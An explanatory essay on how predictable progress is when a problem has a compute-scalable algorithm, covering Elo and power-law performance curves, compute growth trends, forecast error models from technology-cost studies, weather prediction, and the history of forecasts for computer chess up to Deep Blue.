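# How predictable progress is on problems with and without a scalable algorithm

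## Two kinds of unsolved problem

Progress on an unsolved problem is much easier to forecast when a method already exists that improves with more computing power. In 1985, for example, no computer could beat the world champion at either chess or Go. Chess programs worked by searching through possible continuations, and faster machines made them stronger. Go programs lost to ordinary club players, and faster machines helped them little. An observer in 1985 could have extended the trend in chess programs' strength to estimate when they would reach the champion's level, but had no comparable trend to extend for Go.

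### Terms

*Compute* is the amount of computation used on a problem, measured in elementary operations or, for game programs, in positions examined. A *performance curve* plots how well one method does against the compute it uses. A *scalable algorithm* is a known method whose results improve measurably and steadily with more compute, however inefficient it is now. A chess program that would need a million times today's compute to win the world championship still counts, provided each increase along the way makes it better.

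A *problem with no known method* is one where no existing procedure makes measurable progress with any practical amount of compute. Go was nearly such a problem in 1985. A *breakthrough* is the discovery of a method that makes measurable progress where none did before.

Performance in games is usually measured by *Elo rating*, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. Only differences matter, so a gain of 200 points means the same for a beginner as for a master. This makes a straight line on a plot of Elo against compute meaningful.

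The *compute trend* is the growth over time of the compute that people can afford and choose to spend on a problem. The two amounts can differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, the compute a dollar buys for AI training has grown about 1.35-fold a year since 2010, while the compute used to train notable systems has grown about fourfold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first implies that spending grew roughly threefold a year. The report's successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Such a trend can end because chips stop improving or because investors lose patience.

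### Two different questions

When a problem has a scalable algorithm, a forecaster asks how good the results will be, by when and at what cost. The performance curve shows how much compute a given level of performance requires, the compute trend shows the year when that much will be available, and prices show what it will cost. All of these can be wrong, but a forecaster can estimate the size of the error and how far it would shift the date.

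If a problem has no known method of solution, it is uncertain when, or whether, someone will find one. There is no trend to extrapolate, and no one can calculate how much sooner, if at all, doubling the number of machines would produce a breakthrough. This suggests that extrapolation can predict progress on problems with a scalable algorithm, whereas we can only spread the probability of a breakthrough over many years.

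Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made almost the same distinction in *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of published forecasts of human-level AI. They separated predictions that depend on "grind", a great deal of work and money, from predictions that depend on "insight", new and unexpected ideas. People forecast grind fairly well. Forecast release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Their extreme case is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a predictable curve.

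Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of a problem that requires insight. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when it will be proved, and anyone who did would need far wider error bars. Its age is some evidence that a proof is not imminent, but provides little basis for a forecast. They argued that human-level AI, if it requires insight, is even harder to predict, because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement and lacks only a proof, while nobody knows what the missing insights for AI would be. Prediction would be easier if any one of several insights were enough, but they wanted good grounds before assuming that.

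Grind is a broader category than a scalable algorithm because it includes human labour as well as compute. Progress by grind should be predictable for much the same reason: many small contributions add up, and no single one decides the outcome. Armstrong and Sotala add that a grind forecast is credible only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough. Many of the predictions they found simply named the year in which computers would match the brain's processing power, with no argument that software would follow.

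Luke Muehlhauser, writing in 2013 for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argued that computing power is fairly predictable but fundamental mathematical insights are not, and that even their order is hard to guess. His example was the mathematician David Hilbert, who reportedly told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved and that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. None would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, that is, not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That last proof came within a few years, while Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. This is a single, second-hand anecdote, but Hilbert knew these problems about as well as anyone alive, so ignorance of the field is unlikely to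 explain his error.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had also suggested that extrapolating from hardware may be more useful for whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer, because the "software" already exists in the brain and much of the remaining work looks like engineering. Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody had yet emulated even a simple worm, and that the remaining neuroscience was probably less predictable than hardware. In a later study for the funder Open Philanthropy, last updated in 2016, he made a related economic argument that incentives are stronger for achieving a capability, such as a certain amount of computation for a certain price, than for any particular technical solution. If one route to cheaper computation closes, people can still make money by finding another.

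Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has applied a version of this distinction to the history of his own field. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research, give or take a few years. He has a stake in the last of these. The transcript published by his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, has a chapter titled "We are squarely an age of research company". Still, his chronology illustrates how a field can exhaust a method that scales and then need a new idea, a change that a fixed sorting of problems would hide.

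The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes fundamental conceptual breakthroughs as rare, and hard to predict because there is so little data on them. It says they "cannot be easily forecasted by extrapolating past trends", which means that forecasting them this way is difficult, not impossible. Statistical models of past benchmark results offer some evidence that sudden large jumps are unlikely, but they cannot rule them out. The report also gives a measured rate for the gradual refinement of existing algorithms, which reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. So progress that depends on ideas rather than hardware can still follow a trend when it comes from frequent small improvements, but conceptual breakthroughs are too rare to form one.

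The corresponding section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on capabilities by 2030, omits the passage on breakthroughs. It instead presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from a stall to an acceleration, and treats all of them as plausible. A lack of breakthroughs is one possible cause of the stall, while significant breakthroughs help drive the acceleration. The section gives no dates for breakthroughs, so it seems to keep the substance of the earlier view without the wording.

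### Testing for a scalable algorithm

Researchers can find out which kind of problem they have by running the method with several different amounts of compute and checking whether the results improve steadily. The method and the measure of success have to stay fixed, and the compute should preferably change by large factors, because noise can hide the effect of a doubling.

In an invented example, a game program has an Elo rating of 1,400 when it examines 1,000 positions per move, 1,610 at 10,000, 1,790 at 100,000 and 2,000 at a million. It gains about 200 points for each tenfold increase, so each version should score about 76 percent against the version with a tenth of its compute. The program is a scalable algorithm over the range tested. If the ratings had been 1,400, 1,430, 1,425 and 1,440, a thousandfold increase would have added only 40 points, and waiting for faster machines would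 have helped little. A stricter test fits a line to the smaller runs and checks whether it predicts the result of the largest.

Researchers have run this test extensively on language models. In a 2022 experiment that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* reproduces, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes with different amounts of compute. The models' error in predicting the next word fell along a regular curve as compute grew. Formulas fitted to such results, known as scaling laws, have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute, a far wider range than is available for most technologies. But these laws are empirical, and there is no mathematical guarantee that they hold beyond the range of the data.

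The test can miss a method that does scale. If the measure is all-or-nothing, small gains don't show up until they add up to a success. For instance, language models' ability to add large numbers step by step appeared only once the models had reached a certain size. Some algorithmic innovations also help more at large scale than at small scale, so small experiments don't show their full benefit. A flat result is therefore weaker evidence than a rising one, particularly when the budget covers only a narrow range.

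A rising curve can also mislead if it tracks the wrong thing. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but says it is hard to know which height on the line matters. One can project a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, without knowing how well a model at that level will play chess. This objection is weak against an Elo forecast for chess, where the measure and the goal are nearly the same, and much stronger where the curve stands in for something nobody has measured directly.

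### A difference of degree

Almost any well-defined problem has some procedure that would solve it with enough compute. Scott Alexander, in a passage filed under *Moore's Law* on a wiki of his writings, points out that one could play Go by searching the entire tree of possible games, but this would take vastly more compute than the world has. Leonid Levin's universal search is another general procedure, which runs all possible programs in parallel until one produces an answer that passes a check. Neither helps a forecaster, which is why the definition of a problem with no known method includes the word "affordable". A procedure is of no practical use if reaching its first visible gain would take more compute than any budget could cover.

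However, there is no sharp line between feasible and infeasible amounts of compute. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) examines how theorists have tried to make "feasible computation" precise, and cites an objection from the philosopher Michael Dummett. If a computation of n steps is feasible, then one of n + 1 steps surely is too, yet not every number of steps can be feasible. A forecaster can still ask whether the performance curve reaches the goal within the compute that the trend might plausibly supply over the period of interest. The exact cutoff matters little when one method falls short by a factor of ten and another by a factor of 10^100.

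Better algorithms also change which problems are practical to solve. Ladha and colleagues use the example of linear programming, the task of maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The first known method, from 1947, usually runs quickly, but in the worst case its number of steps grows like 2^n, where n is the number of variables. A later method reduced the worst case to about n^4. This mattered in theory, but the method was still too slow for practical use. The best method now known has a worst case of about n^2.38. For a thousand variables, ignoring constants and the length of the input numbers, the worst case fell from roughly 10^301 steps to 10^12 and then to about 10^7.

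A method may also scale for a while and then stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates its stalling scenario with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits. Someone looking only at the speeds from those three decades would have had no warning of the plateau. The compute trend can break in the same way, and whether it has broken may depend on what one measures. The speed at which a single processor runs instructions in sequence stopped following its old trend in 2004, as Muehlhauser noted for MIRI, while the amount of computation that a dollar buys kept growing. A chess program could keep benefiting from that growth only if it could divide its search among many processors.

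## How a forecast is made from a performance curve and growth in computing power

For a problem with a scalable algorithm, a forecaster substitutes the compute trend, C(t), into the performance curve, P = f(C), to get performance as a function of time, P(t) = f(C(t)). The forecast date is the year in which P(t) reaches the target.

### The formulas

A curve fitted to runs at several affordable scales supplies f, and records of past machines and budgets supply the compute trend. If compute has grown by a constant factor each year, its logarithm follows a straight line:

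log10 C(t) = log10 C(0) + g·t

Here g is the growth of compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A g of 0.30 means compute doubles every year, and a g of 0.15 means it doubles every two years.

The next step depends on the shape of the performance curve. Elo ratings usually call for the log-linear form:

P = a + b·log10 C

The slope b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Substituting the compute trend gives P(t) = P(0) + b·g·t, so performance rises by b·g a year, and the time needed to gain ΔP is

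t = ΔP / (b·g)

A gain of ΔP points multiplies the compute required by 10^(ΔP/b), where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 100, a gain of 100 points takes ten times the original compute, 200 points takes a hundred times, and 300 points takes a thousand times. Progress looks steady over the years only because compute grows exponentially. If the price of compute stayed constant, each further point would soon cost too much.

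The other common form is a power law, which usually describes an error E that shrinks as compute grows:

E = k·C^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in compute now removes a fixed percentage of the remaining error, not a fixed amount. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is 4 times if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times if α is 0.1. When compute grows steadily, the time needed to reduce the error from E0 to E1 is log10(E0/E1) / (α·g). The scaling laws for language models have this power-law form, often with an added constant for the error that no amount of compute removes.

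The two forms are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of compute. Suppose a method has an error of 10 units and a tenfold increase in compute reduces it to 9. After three tenfold increases, the log-linear form predicts an error of 7.0 and the power law 7.3, a difference that noise could easily hide. After ten, the log-linear form predicts zero error, whereas the power law still predicts 3.5. A forecast far beyond the data therefore depends on the choice of formula as well as on the measurements.

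### Compute and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied how performance had grown with computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They estimated the computing power that successive systems used and fitted a straight line to performance against its logarithm. Economists had more often looked at spending on information technology, which is an awkward measure because this year's chip may be much more powerful than last year's and cost the same.

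Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The fitted line accounted for 88% of the variation in performance in chess (an R-squared of 0.88), but only 49% in Go. Two Go programs with the same compute could therefore have very different ratings, as one would expect in a game whose programs changed method over time. This makes the Go slope a much weaker basis for a forecast than the chess slope.

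The other three fields, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, have practical uses. In weather prediction, a tenfold increase in compute reduced the error of three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, according to MIT News' *Q&A* with Neil Thompson. Performance also followed compute closely in protein folding, which here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. In oil exploration, companies use some of the world's largest computers to interpret seismic data and find oil. This task is unusual because it gets harder over time. Companies drill the easy wells first, so gains in drilling success understate the effect of the extra compute. Across the five fields, compute accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement.

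Thompson, Ge and Manso also fitted power laws, the form economists usually assume when relating inputs to output. They concluded that linear improvements in these fields had required exponential increases in compute, which would explain why Moore's law mattered so much and why a slowdown in it is worrying.

### A worked example from chess

In the chess data compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. This is a factor of about 1.38, or a doubling every 26 months. Multiplying by the slope gives the predicted rate of progress:

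242 × 0.14 ≈ 34 Elo points a year

The observed rate was 37.6, and the calculation comes within about 10 percent of it. This only shows that the numbers are consistent, because the slope and the growth rate come from the same history as the ratings they reproduce. A real test would be to fit the slope to the earlier years and use it to predict the later ones.

Suppose someone wants a program 500 points stronger than today's best, which would score about 95 percent against it. The formula gives a wait of 500 / 34, or about 15 years. The program would need 10^(500/242), or about 116, times today's compute. Someone unwilling to wait could try to buy it all now, if the program can use that many processors. If compute grew only because prices fell, running the stronger program would cost about 116 times today's bill if run now, about 12 times in seven years, and the same as today's bill in 15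 years.

The table shows how the waiting time for 500 points changes with the two inputs.

| Elo gain per tenfold compute | Compute doubles every 4.3 years (g = 0.07) | Compute doubles every 2.2 years (g = 0.14) | Compute doubles every year (g = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 years | 18 years | 8 years |
| 242 | 30 years | 15 years | 7 years |
| 300 | 24 years | 12 years | 6 years |

The date depends on the product of b and g, so halving either one doubles the wait. The slope b is easier to estimate, because a programmer can measure it within weeks by running one program at different speeds. The growth rate g has to hold for 15 years, and it depends on chip makers and on budgets that nobody has set yet. For a distant target, I expect the growth rate to contribute more of the error in most cases.

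### How much of the gain came from compute

The main objection to these figures is that algorithms improved over the same years. Chess programmers found better ways to search and evaluate positions while their machines were getting faster, so the slope of a line fitted to performance against compute includes the gains from better algorithms as well as those from faster machines.

If each tenfold increase in compute adds β points and better algorithms add s points a year, performance rises by β·g + s points a year, where g is the number of tenfold increases in compute per year. The fitted slope is then β + s/g, not β. For example, if half of the progress in chess came from algorithms, the true effect of compute would be 121 points per tenfold increase, and algorithms would have added about 17 points a year.

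As long as both trends continue, the error doesn't change the forecast of 15 years for 500 points, but it matters if compute growth speeds up or slows down. If compute growth doubled, the forecast from the fitted slope would be 7.4 years, while the gain would actually take 9.8 years. If compute stopped growing, the fitted slope would imply no further progress, while better algorithms alone would add the 500 points in about 30 years.

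Because any two quantities that rise for decades will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other, Thompson, Ge and Manso also compared changes in performance with changes in compute. In this stricter test, the chess slope fell from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, and R-squared fell from 0.88 to 0.03. Noisy ratings and the irregular release of new programs obscure short-term changes much more than progress over decades, so these drops don't show that compute hardly matters. But they do mean that the historical record alone cannot establish 242 as the effect of compute. At the lower slope, a gain of 500 points would take 38 years without better algorithms.

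Their reply to the objection relies on engineering tests. Weather services spend tens of millions of dollars on a computer, and Thompson told MIT News that they first check whether running a model for twice as long improves its forecasts. They buy a machine fast enough to finish the longer run in time only after this check. He also pointed to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose computing power rose in large jumps as it installed bigger computers, and whose forecasts improved sharply when it did.

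This is good evidence that compute causes improvement in weather prediction. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the fitted slopes, and it does not apply to chess, where the equivalent test is to vary how long a fixed program searches. Thompson also conceded that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more compute. He thinks much of the ingenuity in these fields goes into making use of larger machines. If so, there may be no unique way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms, because neither the new machine nor the redesigned program would have improved results much without the other. A forecast based on the historical slope then also assumes that the redesigning will continue.

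### How the error grows with the horizon

Even a correct trend leaves room for error, and the size of that error is itself partly predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked it out for the falling costs of technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, the log cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year shifts the whole future path of costs, and they do not tend to return to the old trend line.

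The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it T years from the latest value. Two errors result. The T future shocks add up, and since they are independent their total has a variance of K²·T. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by T. Together they give

error variance = K² × (T + T²/m)

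The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the trend dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Because K is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the normalised squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a correction that matters only for short records.

In their transistor data, log cost fell by 0.50 a year over 38 years, or about 39 percent a year, with yearly shocks of size K = 0.24. A ten-year forecast from that record predicts a 148-fold fall in cost, with a range of about 63-fold to 350-fold at one standard deviation either way. Because costs fall so fast, this range amounts to an error of only about 1.7 years in the date a given price is reached. A slower trend makes that date harder to forecast, even if the trend is less noisy. For solar modules, the yearly shocks are smaller (K = 0.15),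 but log cost fell by only 0.10 a year, so the same calculation from 33 years of data gives an error of more than five years.

### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past data as if the later data did not yet exist. They used 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and made 6,391 forecasts. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead.

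The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well, but they chose the strength of the autocorrelation to produce that match, and estimates from the individual series were lower on average. To match the observed errors, a forecaster should widen the simple error bars by about 40 percent, which turns the 1.7 years for transistors into about 2.4. At the longest horizons, where data were sparse, actual progress was also slightly slower than predicted.

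The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from each complete series, whereas a forecaster at the time would have seen only the early years and might have extrapolated a trend that later vanished. The test is therefore better evidence of how well one can forecast a trend that turns out to be real than of how to recognise such a trend.

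Their forecast for solar modules can now be checked against newer data. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and ten more years of the same drift would have brought the cost to about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical cost of $260 per kilowatt for 2023, or $0.26 per watt. The two figures use dollars of different years, and correcting for inflation would make the actual cost a little lower. The cost fell faster than forecast but stayed well within the error bars.

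A later test is closer in structure to a forecast from compute. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied Wright's law, according to which cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Cost depends on production, which itself grows over time, just as performance depends on compute. For this case they derived

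error variance = σ² × (T + (sum of future growth)² / (sum of squared past growth))

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to cost. If production always grows at the same rate, this reduces to T + T²/m, the same as for a plain time trend.

The formula has two consequences for forecasts based on compute. First, faster growth makes them less reliable. If compute grows twice as fast in future as it did in the past, the part of the variance that comes from the uncertain slope quadruples. With 30 years of data and a 15-year horizon, that doubles the total variance. Second, uneven past growth makes forecasts more reliable, because a slope is easier to estimate when the input has varied a lot. The sudden jumps in the weather service's computing power therefore help, as do experiments that deliberately vary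 a program's compute.

Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law and a plain time trend performed about equally well on data for 51 products, even though the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production. Production had mostly grown at a smooth exponential rate, so it added little information beyond the year. An earlier test by Alberth in 2008 had found Wright's law far better. If the newer result carries over to compute, extending a chart of past ratings should work about as well as combining a performance curve with a forecast of compute, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. The performance curve becomes valuable when that rate changes, or when someone wants to know how much a larger budget would improve performance.

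A forecast can also go wrong when only part of a total is improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines had become about 4 percent cheaper a year, while the other investment costs of wind energy, such as installation and permits, had not fallen. They therefore expect the total cost to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas extrapolating from past totals would predict a further fall. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year, and they see no such floor. Similarly, if 5 percent of a program's work has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make it more than 20 times faster, although extrapolating from the first few would suggest a much larger speedup.

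They also point out that deployment, the input to the curve, cannot keep growing exponentially at its present rate, because solar and wind would then supply all useful energy by around 2036. Allowing for a slowdown raises their median forecast for the cost of solar energy in 2050 from $8 per megawatt-hour to between $12 and $15. Growth in spending on compute must also slow eventually, since spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

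Farmer is an author of all three studies, and Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, describes this line of research as a decade of work at one Oxford institute. The studies also concern the cost of products, so applying them to algorithms assumes that the performance of algorithms behaves in the same way. Still, they include a record of how large the errors were, which most technology forecasts lack.

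### Weather prediction

Numerical weather prediction is a clear example of a scalable algorithm outside games. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and uses the equations of physics to calculate how these change over a short time step. Repeating this calculation many times produces a forecast. Smaller boxes capture smaller features, such as individual storms and valleys.

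Doubling the resolution takes about eight times the compute, as Thompson, Ge and Manso note. Halving the width of the boxes in both horizontal directions quadruples their number. The time step must also be halved, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves can cross more than about one box per step. Four times the boxes and twice the steps make eight times the work, and additional vertical layers would add to the work. Resolution therefore follows a power law in compute with an exponent of one third, so boxes a tenth as wide need a thousand times the compute.

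Thompson estimates that weather services have increased the compute used for their models a trillionfold. If they had used all of it to improve resolution, the grid boxes would have become 10,000 times narrower, but they also used it for more detailed physics and for repeated runs from slightly different starting conditions.

The average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or about 0.6°F per decade. If each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, this rate corresponds to computing power doubling about every 19 months. The improvement came partly in steps, as new machines arrived, but over several decades the steps form a usable trend.

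If the log-linear form holds and compute keeps growing at that rate, the error would reach 2.0°F in 2033, 16 years after 2017, with a thousand times the compute. A power law through the same two endpoints gives 2045 and requires more than a hundred thousand times the compute. The power law is more believable over long horizons, because the log-linear form eventually predicts an error below zero, which is impossible. Even the power law may be too optimistic, because small errors in the initial measurements grow over the course of a weather forecast, and a faster computer does not remove them.

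Models that learn from past weather records have since reduced the computing power needed to make a forecast. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while a physical model needs a supercomputer. However, GraphCast was trained on records that physical models had helped to reconstruct.

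## Chess: forecasts made from search speed

Chess has a long record of forecasts about when a computer would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in May 1997, defeating Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. The earliest forecasts came before anyone had measured how much stronger a chess program becomes when it runs faster. Later forecasts relied on such measurements, and most were much closer to the actual date.

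### Forecasts without a performance curve

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. The forecast was 29 years too early. In the passage reproduced on *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, they cited recent developments and the speed of research, but they had very little to extrapolate from. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), no program could follow the rules of chess until 1958, and none matched an average tournament player until eight years later.

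David Levy, then the Scottish champion, took the opposite view. In 1968 he bet £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie each took half of the bet, as Levy and Newborn recount in *The Levy Bet* (1982). Levy later wrote in the Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play* that the stake was more than half a year's salary. He won in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The Chessprogramming wiki records that he won a second bet in 1984 and lost 0–4 to the machine Deep Thought in 1989.

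Winning the bet is weak evidence that Levy could forecast progress, since he would have won it whether computers needed another 11 years to beat him or another 100. In 1973 he speculated that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. He added that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. By 1979 he had changed his mind. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the machine Hitech passed 2,400, the rating required for International Master, in 1988.

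### How speed buys depth

A chess program lists the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each of them, then the replies to those, and so on. Each move by one player is called a *ply*. At the end of each sequence of moves, the program scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the pieces and features such as king safety. It then works backwards to find its own best move, assuming that each player always chooses their best move.

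Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of legal moves in a typical position. *Alpha-beta pruning* reduces this factor without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3, and then considers a second move to which the opponent has a reply that limits the score to 2. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they could only make that move worse. In the best case, the program examines only about the square root of the full number of positions, so each extra ply multiplies the number by about 6, the factor Hsu and colleagues use.

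If a search to depth d takes about 6^d positions, a program that becomes k times faster can search log k / log 6 plies deeper in the same time. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply, a tenfold increase adds 1.3, and a thousandfold increase adds 3.9.

Greater depth makes a program stronger because it replaces guesses with calculation. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a program that looks exactly eight plies ahead and finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn on the last ply. If the opponent can take a knight back on the ninth, the gain is illusory, and a slightly deeper search would show this. Programs reduce such errors by following sequences of captures to their end, but every search still stops at some point and can miss what comes next.

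Search depth can be calculated from search speed, but the rating gain from each extra ply has to be measured in experiments. If that gain is constant, strength rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### Belle's matches against itself

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the earliest attempts to relate chess programs' strength to their speed to James Gillogly and Monty Newborn, who worked independently in 1978. Gillogly drew a "technology curve" of playing strength against the logarithm of machine power. Newborn compared programs' tournament results with the number of positions they examined in three minutes, the average time for a move. He hypothesized that each doubling of speed adds about 100 rating points. This is equivalent to about 330 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 260 for each additional ply, which requires a sixfold increase.

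Newborn's data came from different programs, and the ones running on faster machines may also have been better written. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs avoided this problem by playing his chess machine, Belle, against itself. The two sides ran the same software and differed only in search depth.

In the first experiment, published in 1982, each version from 3 to 7 plies played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The extra ply added an average of 246 points, close to Newborn's figure, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with depth. In the second, published in 1983 with Joe Condon, every version from 4 to 9 plies played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all. The gain averaged 217 points per ply but seemed to shrink beyond six or seven plies.

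These matches were too short to show whether the curve was flattening. A lead of 246 rating points corresponds to a score of about 80 percent, or 16 out of 20. The standard error of a scoring rate w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), which here is about 9 percentage points. The 95 percent range for one match is therefore about 63 to 98 percent, which corresponds to a lead of anywhere from roughly 90 to more than 600 rating points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games to detect diminishing returns, and found that no experiment before his own could measure the differences reliably.

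The average rating gain from each extra ply of search was similar across programs. Hitech gained 195 points per ply, a version of it with much of its chess knowledge removed gained 232, and two later programs gained 200 and 228. This agreement is probably not due to chance, although all the programs might share a bias. When a program plays itself, the deeper version searches everything the shallower one does and more, which may exaggerate how much depth helps against a human, who thinks differently.

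Heinz then ran a much larger test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, in seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each. The seventh ply added 169 points, and each further ply added less, down to 84 points for the twelfth. This confirmed, at least for Fritz, the diminishing returns that Belle's results had only suggested. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more, with draws rising from about 31 to 52 percent of games, but it didn't lose more often.

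In 2005, Thompson recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 plies. This was about right, but he was recalling it after the outcome was known.

### The Deep Blue team's projection

Feng-hsiung Hsu and other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, the machine that later beat Levy. By 1990 it examined 750,000 positions a second and had performed at a rating above 2,600. Some of the team had moved to IBM, where they planned a successor that would examine a billion positions a second. They projected a rating of 3,400 for it, about 500 points above Kasparov's record.

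Increasing the search speed from 750,000 to a billion positions per second is a gain of about 1,300-fold, which adds four plies if each ply takes six times the work. The team reported that each additional ply had added about 200 rating points since the 1970s, so four plies should add 800 points to the existing 2,600. This is a little under 260 points per tenfold increase in speed. The team expected the machine to seriously challenge the champion through speed alone, and thought it would win with other planned improvements, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

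Kasparov disagreed. He accepted that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He argued that the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses.

The forecast was wrong about both the hardware and how much the added speed would raise the rating. Deep Blue, which won in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, according to Simon and Seirawan (1997). It came five years later than hoped and ran at a fifth of the planned speed. At that speed the team's rule gives a rating of about 3,220, enough to score about five points out of six against Kasparov. Deep Blue scored three and a half, which corresponds to a rating about 60 points above his. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but other evidence also puts Deep Blue below the rule's prediction. Regan discusses a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts Deep Blue at a search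 depth of 13 plies and a rating of only 2,700 to 2,750, although earlier machines had followed a nearly straight line.

Deep Blue still won because the plan included a large margin. A projected lead of 500 points left room for a slower machine and a flatter curve. A projected lead of only 50 points from the same data would have given little reason for confidence.

The compute trend also depended on IBM's decision to spend money. The team had started Deep Thought with about $5,000. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that IBM became interested after Hitech and Deep Thought had each beaten a respected grandmaster, because beating the champion would bring recognition. No one could have predicted this investment from the trend in chip prices, and without it a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have come later.

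### The forecasts compared with 1997

Levy published his own extrapolation in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). According to Heinz, Levy plotted the best tournament results by computers against the year, with no separate estimate of compute. Accounts differ on the date this gave. Levy wrote in 2016 that he had predicted 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. But in the Usenet thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley reported that the extrapolation gave 1994, citing a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn.

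Whitley wrote before the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced him, whereas Levy was describing his own success 30 years later. Both accounts could be right if the line reached the champion's rating in 1994 and Levy allowed a few more years for a match, but neither man mentions this. Either way, the forecast was off by at most three years.

The same book reported a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. On average, they expected a program to be able to defeat the world champion by 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", as David Cahlander did. Whitley thought the median was about 2000. Levy himself answered 2014, which suggests he didn't have much faith in his own graph.

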